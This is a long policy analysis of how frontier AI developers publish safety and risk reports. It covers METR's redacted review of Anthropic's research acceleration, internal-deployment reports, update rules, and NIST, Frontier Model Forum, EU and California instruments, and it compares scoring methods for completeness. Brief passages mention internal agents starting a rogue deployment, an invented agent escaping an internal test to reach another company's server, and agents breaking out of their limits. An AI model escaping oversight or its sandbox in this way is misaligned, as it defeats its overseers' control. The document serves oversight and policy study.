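| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | How much does AI speed up Anthropic's AI research? |
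| Access | Most capable internal models, and information on their abilities, use and monitoring | Scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, about 15 interviews |
| Company's control over publication | Could remove its own non-public facts or leave without notice | Could remove any non-public information |
| Effect on the evidence | METR reports no important removals beyond those it marked | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |

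The commentator Zvi quotes METR's account of the second exercise in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed much of it before publication. METR could tell readers about the removals and that METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that this was probably mostly because of AI.

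Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

His argument is reasonable, but it means that the faster AI research becomes, the more evidence a company can justify withholding. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sharing such evidence with limited audiences, as METR proposed in 2025, could help. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for this kind of information.

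### A report for each important internal model

Maheshwari and O'Brien wrote their guide with two colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They say that whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report and argue why that use is safe. This argument resembles a safety case, but it covers use by the company's own staff and doesn't wait for a launch.

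California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice all expect developers to report on internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues designed one report to satisfy all three. They hold that harm from internal use requires three risk factors together with at least one of two sources of threat, one of which is an insider. They suggest indicators for each of the six combinations of risk factor and threat source. A company could generally limit the report to its most capable or riskiest internal model, and it would send most of its information about insider threats to regulators in confidence.

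The word "substantially" could let companies avoid reporting on gradual improvements. Three new models in four months, like Anthropic's in 2026, could each be only slightly better than the one before. A company could then argue that none of them required a report, even though the newest was far better than the last model it reported on. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one they reported on.

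### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required since February 2026. The policy describes them as an account of how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic removes some passages before publishing the reports and aims to have outsiders review them.

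GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a schedule of one report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. In GovAI's view, the reports differ from system cards mainly because they assess both overall risk and marginal risk, meaning the part that Anthropic's own models add.

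Anthropic has kept to the timetable so far, at its slower end, with Risk Reports in February and August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's estimate of a roughly doubled rate came less than three months later.

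That estimate matters because Anthropic's policy counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if overall capabilities advance at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's worked example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold, because two years of ninefold growth would fit into one.

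Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. Anthropic's August statement may well have been right at the time, and it concerned the speed of research, not the growth of benchmark scores. But a reader who relied on it in November would have misjudged the risk.

Outside review adds a further delay. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. The second came out almost three months after the report, on the same day as METR's newer findings. Late reviews can still influence the next report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially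 before fully automating it. METR found something similar in the autumn, when staff told it that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance.

OpenAI also reports on this subject outside its launches. *Research acceleration* (2026) updates a September post and estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI believes the law should require such reports. It produced the figures itself and calls the picture partial, but a single launch document could not have shown the trend.

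### Rules for keeping a report current

A rule about updates has to set a deadline for the original report. The latest sensible time to publish is launch day, because customers and attackers get access then. Publishing a week earlier would give outsiders time to find mistakes, but it would also reveal the product before launch. A company could instead show the report to a government body or an independent reviewer that week and publish it at launch.

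Regulators could require an update after named events, such as a new capability, further training, a change to the safeguards, or an incident. Outsiders can often tell whether such an event has happened, which makes the rule easier to enforce. But companies make small changes all the time, and a full report for each would be excessive. Regulators could instead require an update whenever a change makes a statement in the report false or unsupported. This fits the purpose of an update better, but the company has to notice the problem and admit it. The two rules can work together if a named event obliges the company to publish a short note on whether the report's conclusions still hold.

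Each kind of event raises its own difficulty:

- **New capability.** Better software around an unchanged model can raise its ability, so the company needs to keep watching after launch.
- **Further training.** Even a small amount of extra training can weaken a model's refusals. A developer could rerun a short fixed set of tests on each new version and publish the scores.
- **Safeguard change.** A developer may loosen a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions. The report should state which of its test results relied on the old filter.
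- **Incident.** The company may know little in the first days. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on what outside investigators should find out after an AI agent misbehaves, what access they would need and how they should share the results.

Readers also need to know which model a report describes. The product name isn't enough, because a company can replace the model behind it without changing the name. STREAM's criteria on the tested version help, but a report should also give the date. A dated snapshot, which is an unchanged copy of the model, lets an outside researcher repeat a test on the same model months later.

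The safety framework needs a version number too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One of them changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so the February and August Risk Reports came out under different definitions of the same danger. Readers need to know about that change when they compare the two reports.

Anthropic's handling of these versions is a good model for safety reports. Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions on one page with a dated explanation of each change. For four of the eight versions on the page as of May, it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, has no redline, but Anthropic links to its reasons for the new text. It explains small clarifications too. When readers found the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one year ambiguous, Anthropic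 stated which meaning it intended.

Old versions matter most when a company corrects an error. Someone who cited the Astra card's health scores before OpenAI corrected them needs the old and new scores and the reason for the change. If the company replaces the file without keeping the original, outsiders can't check whether a correction was harmless or removed something embarrassing. Assessors should follow the same rule, as METR did when it published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* under a title that shows it has changed.

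### One model over six months

An invented example shows how the proposals would work together. A company publishes a company-wide risk report on 15 December and plans the next for 15 June, the longest interval that Anthropic's schedule allows. It finishes training a new model in January and launches it in March. In April it loosens a filter that had blocked too many students' biology questions. In June it replaces the model with a more capable snapshot under the same name. In July an agent running on the model gets out of an internal test and reaches another company's server. An outside group assesses the company from mid-February to mid-March and takes about nine weeks to publish, as METR did in its pilot.

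| Event | Launch report only | Internal-use report | Risk report every six months | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January: training ends | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 26 January: staff start using the model | Nothing | Report arguing that internal use is safe | Nothing until 15 June, unless the company issues a special update | Assessors study the model from mid-February |
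| 16 March: launch | Full report | Nothing new | Covers the model on 15 June | Public findings in mid-May |
| 20 April: looser filter | Nothing | Nothing | Describes the change on 15 June | Nothing |
| 1 June: new snapshot | New report only if the company treats it as a release | New report if the snapshot is substantially more capable or riskier | Covers the snapshot on 15 June | Nothing until the next assessment |
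| 9 July: incident | Nothing | New report if the company now judges the model riskier | Covers the incident by 15 December, unless the company issues a special update | Separate investigation, if the company agrees |

Staff use the model for seven weeks before launch, and only the internal-use proposal requires the company to publish anything when that period begins. The outside assessors see the model early, but the public doesn't learn their findings until two months after launch. If the company published a risk report every three months, one would have come out on 15 March, the day before launch.

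The end of training is the least visible event in the table. METR's 2025 list would cover it, because METR wants companies to share information about unreleased models, perhaps only with a government body. OpenAI's proposed guidelines would apply earlier, during training.

The looser filter goes unreported for eight weeks. Anthropic's policy commits it to maintain or strengthen its protections against known chemical and biological weapons and to publish updates on them in its Risk Reports. Under a similar promise, the company in the example would have to show on 15 June that the new filter is at least as strong as the old one. But anyone who wanted to exploit the filter would already have had those eight weeks to do it. A change log entry on 20 April wouldn't stop them either, and a very detailed one might help them. Still, an entry would tell customers and researchers that the published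 test results no longer described the product.

Under the six-monthly schedule, a company could go more than five months without reporting the incident. Anthropic's policy provides for updates about individual models between reports, a provision the company refined in May 2026. Laws in some places would also require a company to report the incident. Without such updates or laws, a company embarrassed by the incident could delay explaining it.

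### What regular reporting costs

The company in the example could have to produce about six documents in six months, and some of the work would fall on the people with the least time to spare. For the study of Anthropic, METR met frequently with the two researchers it believed knew the most at the company about measuring AI's effect on research. For its review of the February Risk Report, METR sent more than two dozen questions. METR takes no payment for its assessments and depends on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Even with that money, it would struggle to assess every frontier developer several times a year.

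Short deadlines can also make the evidence worse. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and said the extra time had improved its elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a good reason to allow more time for difficult tests, but a weaker one for delaying a statement that a filter has changed, since that requires no testing.

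Long intervals have the opposite problem, as the August Risk Report showed. A company can reduce it by publishing a long analysis twice a year, with short updates in between that list the statements that no longer hold. Anthropic's policy also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a minor release doesn't need its own. Readers would then have to combine several documents to learn the current position, unless the company maintained a single up-to-date version.

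The most serious drawback is the delay to research. If a company had to finish a report before any employee could use a new model, it would have to stop work while it wrote. It also couldn't write a good report, because companies use internal deployment partly to test for safety. A workable rule would let a small team test the model under strict controls and require the report before the company gives access to the rest of its staff or lets agents run on the model without close supervision. Developers would object that competitors without such a rule could move faster. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet every safety standard regardless of what others do. A report on internal use is a much smaller burden than a pause, but a few weeks' delay with each new model would add up for a company that trains three models in four months.

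## Fifth view: shared guidance should leave developers room for judgement

Supporters of the fifth view think it is too early to specify exactly what a safety report should contain. They want shared guidance to name the topics a report should cover and let each developer decide how much to disclose about each one. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum favour this approach, and so do many standards writers, including those at NIST, the US government's standards institute.

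### Why leave the depth open

Their main argument is that the science of testing is young, so a rule that required today's methods could make weak ones compulsory. In its draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST describes the approaches as "still nascent". It warns that a cheap test may suggest a danger that a more realistic test doesn't confirm, and that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards would work in the real world. The outline of NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific test methods only in an appendix, partly because some are immature.

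In its draft method for designing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for example, NIST also argues for flexibility on the ground that organisations use AI in so many ways. That argument matters less for frontier safety reports, because only a few companies build frontier models and they face much the same dangers.

Fixed lists of required contents also go out of date. STREAM, for example, has no criterion on cheating. Some details would help attackers or competitors, so a rule that required developers to publish everything would need many exceptions. Supporters of this view would rather let each developer decide which details to publish, since the developer knows what they would reveal.

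### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) came out of discussions among experts and reflects the member firms' early thinking. Two dangers shaped it. Published details could help someone make a weapon, and publicity could draw someone's attention to a possibility they hadn't considered. The Forum therefore sorts information by who should see it:

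| Audience | What the Forum would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the field of biology, an outline of the methods, the expertise of any human participants, the model tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings, the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation techniques |
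| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses in a particular model, training data, private test questions |

A developer can move some of these items to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. For example, it would normally name the model it tested, but not if the tests revealed a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of biological attack. The Forum also suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

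The main disagreement was over elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. Many experts wanted developers to publish their methods, but the Forum found too little consensus to put this in the public tier. It suggests that a developer could publish the number of hours its team spent, or a general principle such as giving the model tools. STREAM requires much more. Readers can learn a little from the number of hours about how hard the testers tried, but not whether the testers spent the time well.

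Some experts also told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers need the evidence to check the claim, and a model without the ability gives attackers little to exploit. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but it means readers learn least about the most dangerous models. They also can't tell a developer that is hiding a serious finding from one that ran a poor test, unless an independent party attests to the withheld evidence.

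The tiers are still preliminary, don't bind the Forum's members, and cover only biology. OpenAI's practice of showing its detailed attack scenarios only to selected third parties is consistent with the tiers.

### Partnership on AI's deployment guidance

Partnership on AI published its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment for comment in October 2023. The guidance has a wider scope, and its recommendations depend on how capable a model is and how the developer releases it. A company that lets anyone download a powerful model gets different advice from one that offers a weaker model through its own website.

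The guidance asks developers to publish a "key ingredient list" of computing power, number of parameters, architecture and approach to training data, along with test results, limitations and risks. It also recommends outside evaluation, instructions for companies that build on the model, incident reporting, and disclosure of environmental effects. The guidance is voluntary. Partnership on AI's 2026 review found the leading companies well ahead of the rest in sharing usage information.

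### NIST's drafts

NIST's guide on misuse risk comes from a unit first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The latest version of the guide is the second public draft, from January 2025. It has seven objectives, and the last concerns disclosure. NIST recommends that developers regularly publish:

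- the methods and results of tests before and after release
- the safeguards, and how they differ between the ways customers can get the model
- information about training data that bears on misuse
- steps that companies building on the model should take
- how the developer assesses risk and decides whether to release

Most of these recommendations are qualified. Developers should describe their tests in as much detail as they can without endangering public safety, and share information about their data "when possible". NIST also recommends that they write an internal summary of the weaknesses of their tests and safeguards, shortcomings in their risk management, and any errors found in earlier disclosures. The public might therefore never see the information that critics would find most useful.

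In its comments on the guide, SIIA, a software industry association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where the agency had no technical guidance to offer. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, says NIST adopted many of its suggestions in the second draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) accepted the guide's narrow scope but pointed out that it doesn't help developers prevent bias.

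In January 2026 NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers tests that a computer can run and score without human help. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, testing organisations and companies that use AI, and one of its three parts covers how to analyse and report results. NIST took comments until 31 March. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups welcomed the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about human uplift studies, which STREAM barely covers.

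*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, is the closest document to a standard for model cards. It applies to every kind of AI model, from large language models to simple prediction tools. Its basic template for models has eight headings. Only the one that identifies the model is required, governance is recommended, and the other six, including training and evaluation, are optional.

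Amironesei and Dunietz add a more detailed default version for ordinary use, but a developer could satisfy that one too without mentioning any tests. It would need to identify the model, describe it briefly, give the document a version number and, if outsiders can use the model, state the licence terms. A few other fields become compulsory in special circumstances. The template recommends test results but doesn't require them. It recommends a risk analysis only if someone has publicly documented harm from the model or a similar one, so a new danger would not trigger that recommendation.

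The draft also covers only the model, not the software around it. Classifiers that block dangerous answers are therefore outside its scope, although they are among the main protections for a model like Astra. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that researchers have written too little about documenting whole systems to support a standard. They also say they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for system-level guidance when NIST was still working from an outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

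NIST took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September 2026. It plans to send the final version to the American committee that takes part in international AI standards, where NIST will be "just one voice among many". Any resulting standard would still be voluntary.

### International standards and the G7 questionnaire

That American committee feeds into the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The joint committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, final since 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses effects on people and what information it gives to users. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that the company has a management process, but the standard doesn't specify which dangerous-capability results to publish.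 A later standard, ISO/IEC 12792, classifies the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent, which gives report writers a shared vocabulary.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. They are focusing on "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment tools, rather than frontier models. They released a draft standard on quality management for public comment in October 2025. The standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission formally recognises one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves a similar purpose until such standards exist.

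The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure and report on their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The questionnaire covers a company's general practices, so readers can learn that a company hires outside testers but not what the testers found in a particular model.

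### Advice to evaluators from government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has written advice for anyone who tests models, including developers. Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, contributed the part on disclosure, a blog post titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post has no legal force, but it is unusually clear about the minimum. Evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest.

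Nearly every result should also have a confidence interval. The ministry's example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%, so another model that scored 87% might not be better.

The ministry thinks evaluators should be as open as possible by default, but should withhold dangerous test content, jailbreak techniques that would help attackers, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of future training data. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. It also warns that overly rigid rules could encourage developers to game them.

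In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published the network's practices for automated tests, which have a narrower scope. They leave out the interpretation of results, attempts to break safeguards, and most of the special problems of testing AI agents. Those topics were central to OpenAI's case for releasing Astra. The network and NIST also aren't independent. NIST (2026) hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025 and says that the preliminary consensus from the meeting reflected many of its own efforts.

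### What Europe and California require

The EU's Code of Practice, final since July 2025, asks a company for a "Safety and Security Model Report" on each model that could pose severe risks. The report must describe the model, how the company developed it and how people are likely to use it, and explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The company must also document its risk analysis, tests and safeguards, include any reports from outside evaluators, and update the report as circumstances change. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but the AI Act duties on which the Code is based are binding.

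California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version. Every report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their safety framework. They may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as they safely can. The law doesn't require them to publish the underlying tests, so outsiders would need other ways to verify the summaries.

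### The topics side by side

The next table shows which topics each instrument names for the report or disclosure it recommends. It leaves out the ISO/IEC and European standards, which don't prescribe a safety report, and NIST's benchmark draft, which covers only one kind of test.

| Instrument | Test methods | Results | Safeguards | Training data | Outside testers | Reasons for release | Incidents |
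|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum tiers (public tier) | In outline | Main findings | No | No | No | No | No |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NIST misuse guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | If relevant to misuse | No | Decision process only | Yes |
| NIST documentation draft (default version) | Recommended | Recommended | Partly, optional | Recommended | Optional | No | Recommended if the model was already in use |
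| OECD questionnaire | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government institutes' advice | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ties to the developer | No | No |
| EU Code model report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate report |
| California's SB 53 | Summary | Summary | Partly | No | Extent of involvement | No | Separate report |

Most of the instruments cover test methods and results, but only the EU model report calls for a justification of the release, and the public doesn't normally see that report. NIST's misuse guide comes close by recommending that developers record why they judged the risk of a release acceptable. But it suggests sharing that record with other companies in the supply chain, where appropriate, and doesn't list it among the contents of the public report.

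### Complying while saying little

A "yes" in the table means only that the instrument names the topic. A large developer could publish the basic facts that California requires and add, "We assessed catastrophic risk under our framework and found it to be low. An outside firm took part in one test. We followed the other steps in our framework." This might well comply with SB 53 if every sentence were true, because the law doesn't say how long or detailed a summary must be. OpenAI's Astra card covers the same subjects at great length, but a reader who checked only whether each topic was present would rate the two reports equally.

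Martino Lena makes the same criticism of the EU's Code. A company can meet its requirements whether it discloses little or a lot, so the amount disclosed depends on the company. But the Code compares favourably with California's law because companies must explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable, and the Office can demand more documents if the explanation is inadequate.

Loose wording matters most when a company has something to hide. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the last one is to share details with the public, "where appropriate", as early as feasible. That leaves the decision to the company, which is a poor judge of what is appropriate just after an embarrassing incident.

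Developers don't always follow even the flexible guidance from their own industry body. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that a report on a benchmark include one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. The reports that Reed and colleagues graded that spring came from three of the forum's members, and none included an example. Those reports may have been nearly finished when the advice came out, but the Astra card still has no example for virology.

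### Adopting first and tightening later

Defenders of flexible guidance reply that companies will at least accept it, and that regulators and standards bodies can make it stricter once everyone is used to reporting. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives this some support. Far fewer companies agreed to submit reports in the year its researchers made the indicators stricter, though there may have been other reasons.

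California's law is a better example of tightening. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily when the legislature made both kinds of disclosure compulsory. It could do this quickly because companies already knew how to write the documents. The law specifies which topics they must cover but sets few requirements for depth, which are harder to write and still to come.

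Amironesei and Dunietz's draft lets anyone tighten its template by writing a "profile", an additional set of rules for a particular use. A profile can make an optional heading compulsory, but not the reverse. The Frontier Model Forum or a regulator could therefore write a profile for frontier models that required test results, a risk analysis and the names of outside evaluators. That would be much easier than negotiating a new standard.

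But guidance may not become stricter. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised NIST for adding detail to the misuse guide and asked for five more changes, starting with risk thresholds. The second draft is now almost two years old. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), an industry group, also commented on NIST's work, urging it to ground its documentation standard in "operational realities". NIST's outline of that standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), asked reviewers which parts should be compulsory. The draft that followed made almost none of them compulsory.

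Martino Lena agrees with part of the case for flexibility. She thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. Her public list of judgements would address the argument that testing methods are immature, because a company could still choose its methods if it justified the choice.

A regulator could be even stricter about simple facts, such as the model version, the number of questions and attempts, and who ran the tests. A requirement to report these won't go out of date when a new kind of test appears, and the facts rarely help an attacker. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to prescribe how a company tests for biological risk, but a regulator could still require the company to report how many questions it asked.

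## How completeness can be scored, and what a score depends on

A rule that companies must state the number of test questions is practical because anyone can check whether a company has followed it. Several groups have turned long lists of such items into a single completeness score. The score depends on what the scorers read, how they mark each item and how they add up the marks.

Two studies from the end of 2025 show how much these choices matter. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had disclosed about 80% of what they looked for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same three companies at 16%, 18% and 34%. Both results could be right, because the teams read different documents and used different rubrics (lists of criteria with rules for marking them).

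### Which documents count

Mamirov and colleagues count any public information about a model, including system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, read only the companies' safety frameworks. STREAM covers only a single test in a single report.

SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, covered all public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish much more than small ones and could score higher through volume alone. They also wanted to score standing commitments. Anthropic, for example, described a kind of open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but its framework may not mention it, and a reader can't tell whether the company still does it.

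Under a narrow scope, a company with careful practices but a brief policy gets a low score. Scope can also change the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on their frameworks, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

A score that covers everything a company has made public is a fair measure of its openness, but it gives credit for facts that few readers would ever find. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and five from leading developers, and found 947 different section names, 97 of which contained information on how to use a model. A customer who reads only the system card may learn much less than the score suggests.

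### Yes, no or partly

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point or none for each item, while STREAM also allows half a point. Mamirov and colleagues mark each item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". A report that covers four of ten items in detail and the other six with a vague sentence each would score 40% if only detailed items earn a point, 70% if a vague sentence earns half a point, and 100% if any mention earns a full point.

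Stelling and colleagues score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They made the steps smaller at the ends because they think it takes more precision to tell a complete absence from a bare mention than to separate two middling answers. But this puts the largest steps where the judgement is hardest. A criterion earns 25% if a framework has "partially addressed" it and 50% if it has "moderately addressed" it. They concede that the boundary isn't always sharp, so two reasonable scorers could differ by 25 points on one criterion.

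Graded marks can record differences that yes/no marks would lose. Stelling and colleagues give less credit to a company that "may consider" pausing development than to one that promises to pause. A yes/no scorer would have to count the weaker phrase as either a full commitment or none.

### How much each item counts

The weights in the Atlas reflect the view that information about danger matters most:

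| Part of the Atlas | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 9 | 25% |
| Critical risk | 5 | 20% |
| Model details | 9 | 15% |
| Model data | 3 | 15% |
| Intended use | 3 | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 3 | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 3 | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 1 | 4% |

The items add up to 36, although Mamirov and colleagues give the number as 23, so an outsider repeating the scoring would first have to find out which is right. The weights within the parts are also open to question. The training dataset has the largest weight of any item, at 7%. The results of red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, count for 1%, the same as the developer's name. Safeguards as a whole count for 4%, no more than the model's architecture, though they were central to OpenAI's decision to release Astra.

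Two hypothetical reports illustrate how weights affect a score. Report A meets 90% of the requirements on safety evaluation and critical risk, and 50% of the rest. Report B meets 30% and 80%, respectively. The Atlas weights give the two safety parts 45% of the total, so A scores 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 50 = 68 and B scores 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 80 = 57.5.

| Rule for adding up | Weight of the two safety parts | Report A | Report B |
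|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas weights | 45% | 68 | 57.5 |
| All 36 items count equally | 38.9% | 65.6 | 60.6 |
| All eight parts count equally | 25% | 60 | 67.5 |
| The weaker of the two results decides | Not applicable | 50 | 30 |

A scores higher than B when the safety parts carry more than a third of the weight, and lower when they carry less. Equal weighting still requires a choice between counting every item equally, which puts A ahead, and counting every part equally, which puts B ahead. Neither ranking shows whose model is safer.

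Weighting also changes the ranking of real companies. Stelling and colleagues divide their 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. On this scoring, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%. Without governance, the average of the other three parts puts OpenAI ahead by about 33% to 29%, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, falls from third place to fifth.

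### When an average hides a gap

Any average of item scores lets a company make up for a missing item by documenting another one well. This is acceptable if the items are similarly important, but a long section on bias can't replace a missing test of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for scoring whether the record of an AI agent's test run contains enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. The main score is the lowest mark among the properties that the claim needs. For instance, a claim that a monitor caught an attack would get no credit if nobody had recorded what the monitor saw, however complete the rest of the record was.

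The software he released in July is simpler. It checks 12 fields, scores each 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages the scores. But it also gives a verdict of "insufficient", "conditional" or "sufficient" for a named decision. The verdict can't be higher than "conditional" if any of several key facts, such as the exact model version or who scored the run, is missing or only partly recorded.

He tried it on four records. Two real ones, from a coding session and a web research task, both scored 0.458, but the first didn't identify anyone or anything that had scored the run, while the second lacked a full record of the agent's messages and tool use. An artificial record that he built as a well-documented example scored 0.833 but was still rated only "conditional", because its notes on replaying the decision under other conditions were incomplete. The software never marks that field as more than partly present,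 so it seems no record can currently earn the top verdict. Four records are also too few to show how the rule would work in general use.

A cap suits safety reports better than a plain minimum. A minimum gives a report with one bad section the same score as a report with ten, so a company with ten bad sections has little reason to fix nine of them. With a cap, the company still gains from each improvement, but readers learn that something essential is missing. Someone still has to decide which items are essential, so a smaller version of the dispute over weights remains.

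Another option is to publish several measures instead of one total. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published test results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in one database. It reports separately on whether outsiders could repeat a test, how completely the test's documentation fills the paper's template, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The completeness measure is an average over 28 fields, and the median benchmark reaches 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. Some fields may be missing because the software failed to extract them from the sources.

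Even a higher completeness score would reveal little by itself, because it doesn't show how many parties reported a result or whether their scores agree. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in the database. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

### Items that don't apply or that a company withholds

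STREAM leaves criteria that don't apply to a report out of its total, so the o3 report's 11 of 20 applicable criteria come to 55%, while the Claude Opus 4 report's 11 of 23 come to 48%. If all 28 criteria had counted, both reports would have scored 39%.

Solozobov's design counts inapplicable items as absent. An agent that only reads a file would score lower for having no record of a change, even though it made none. He acknowledges this and plans to correct it. Leaving inapplicable items out of the score is fairer, but it gives companies a reason to argue that difficult items don't apply to them. A scorer can limit this by publishing the reason for every exemption.

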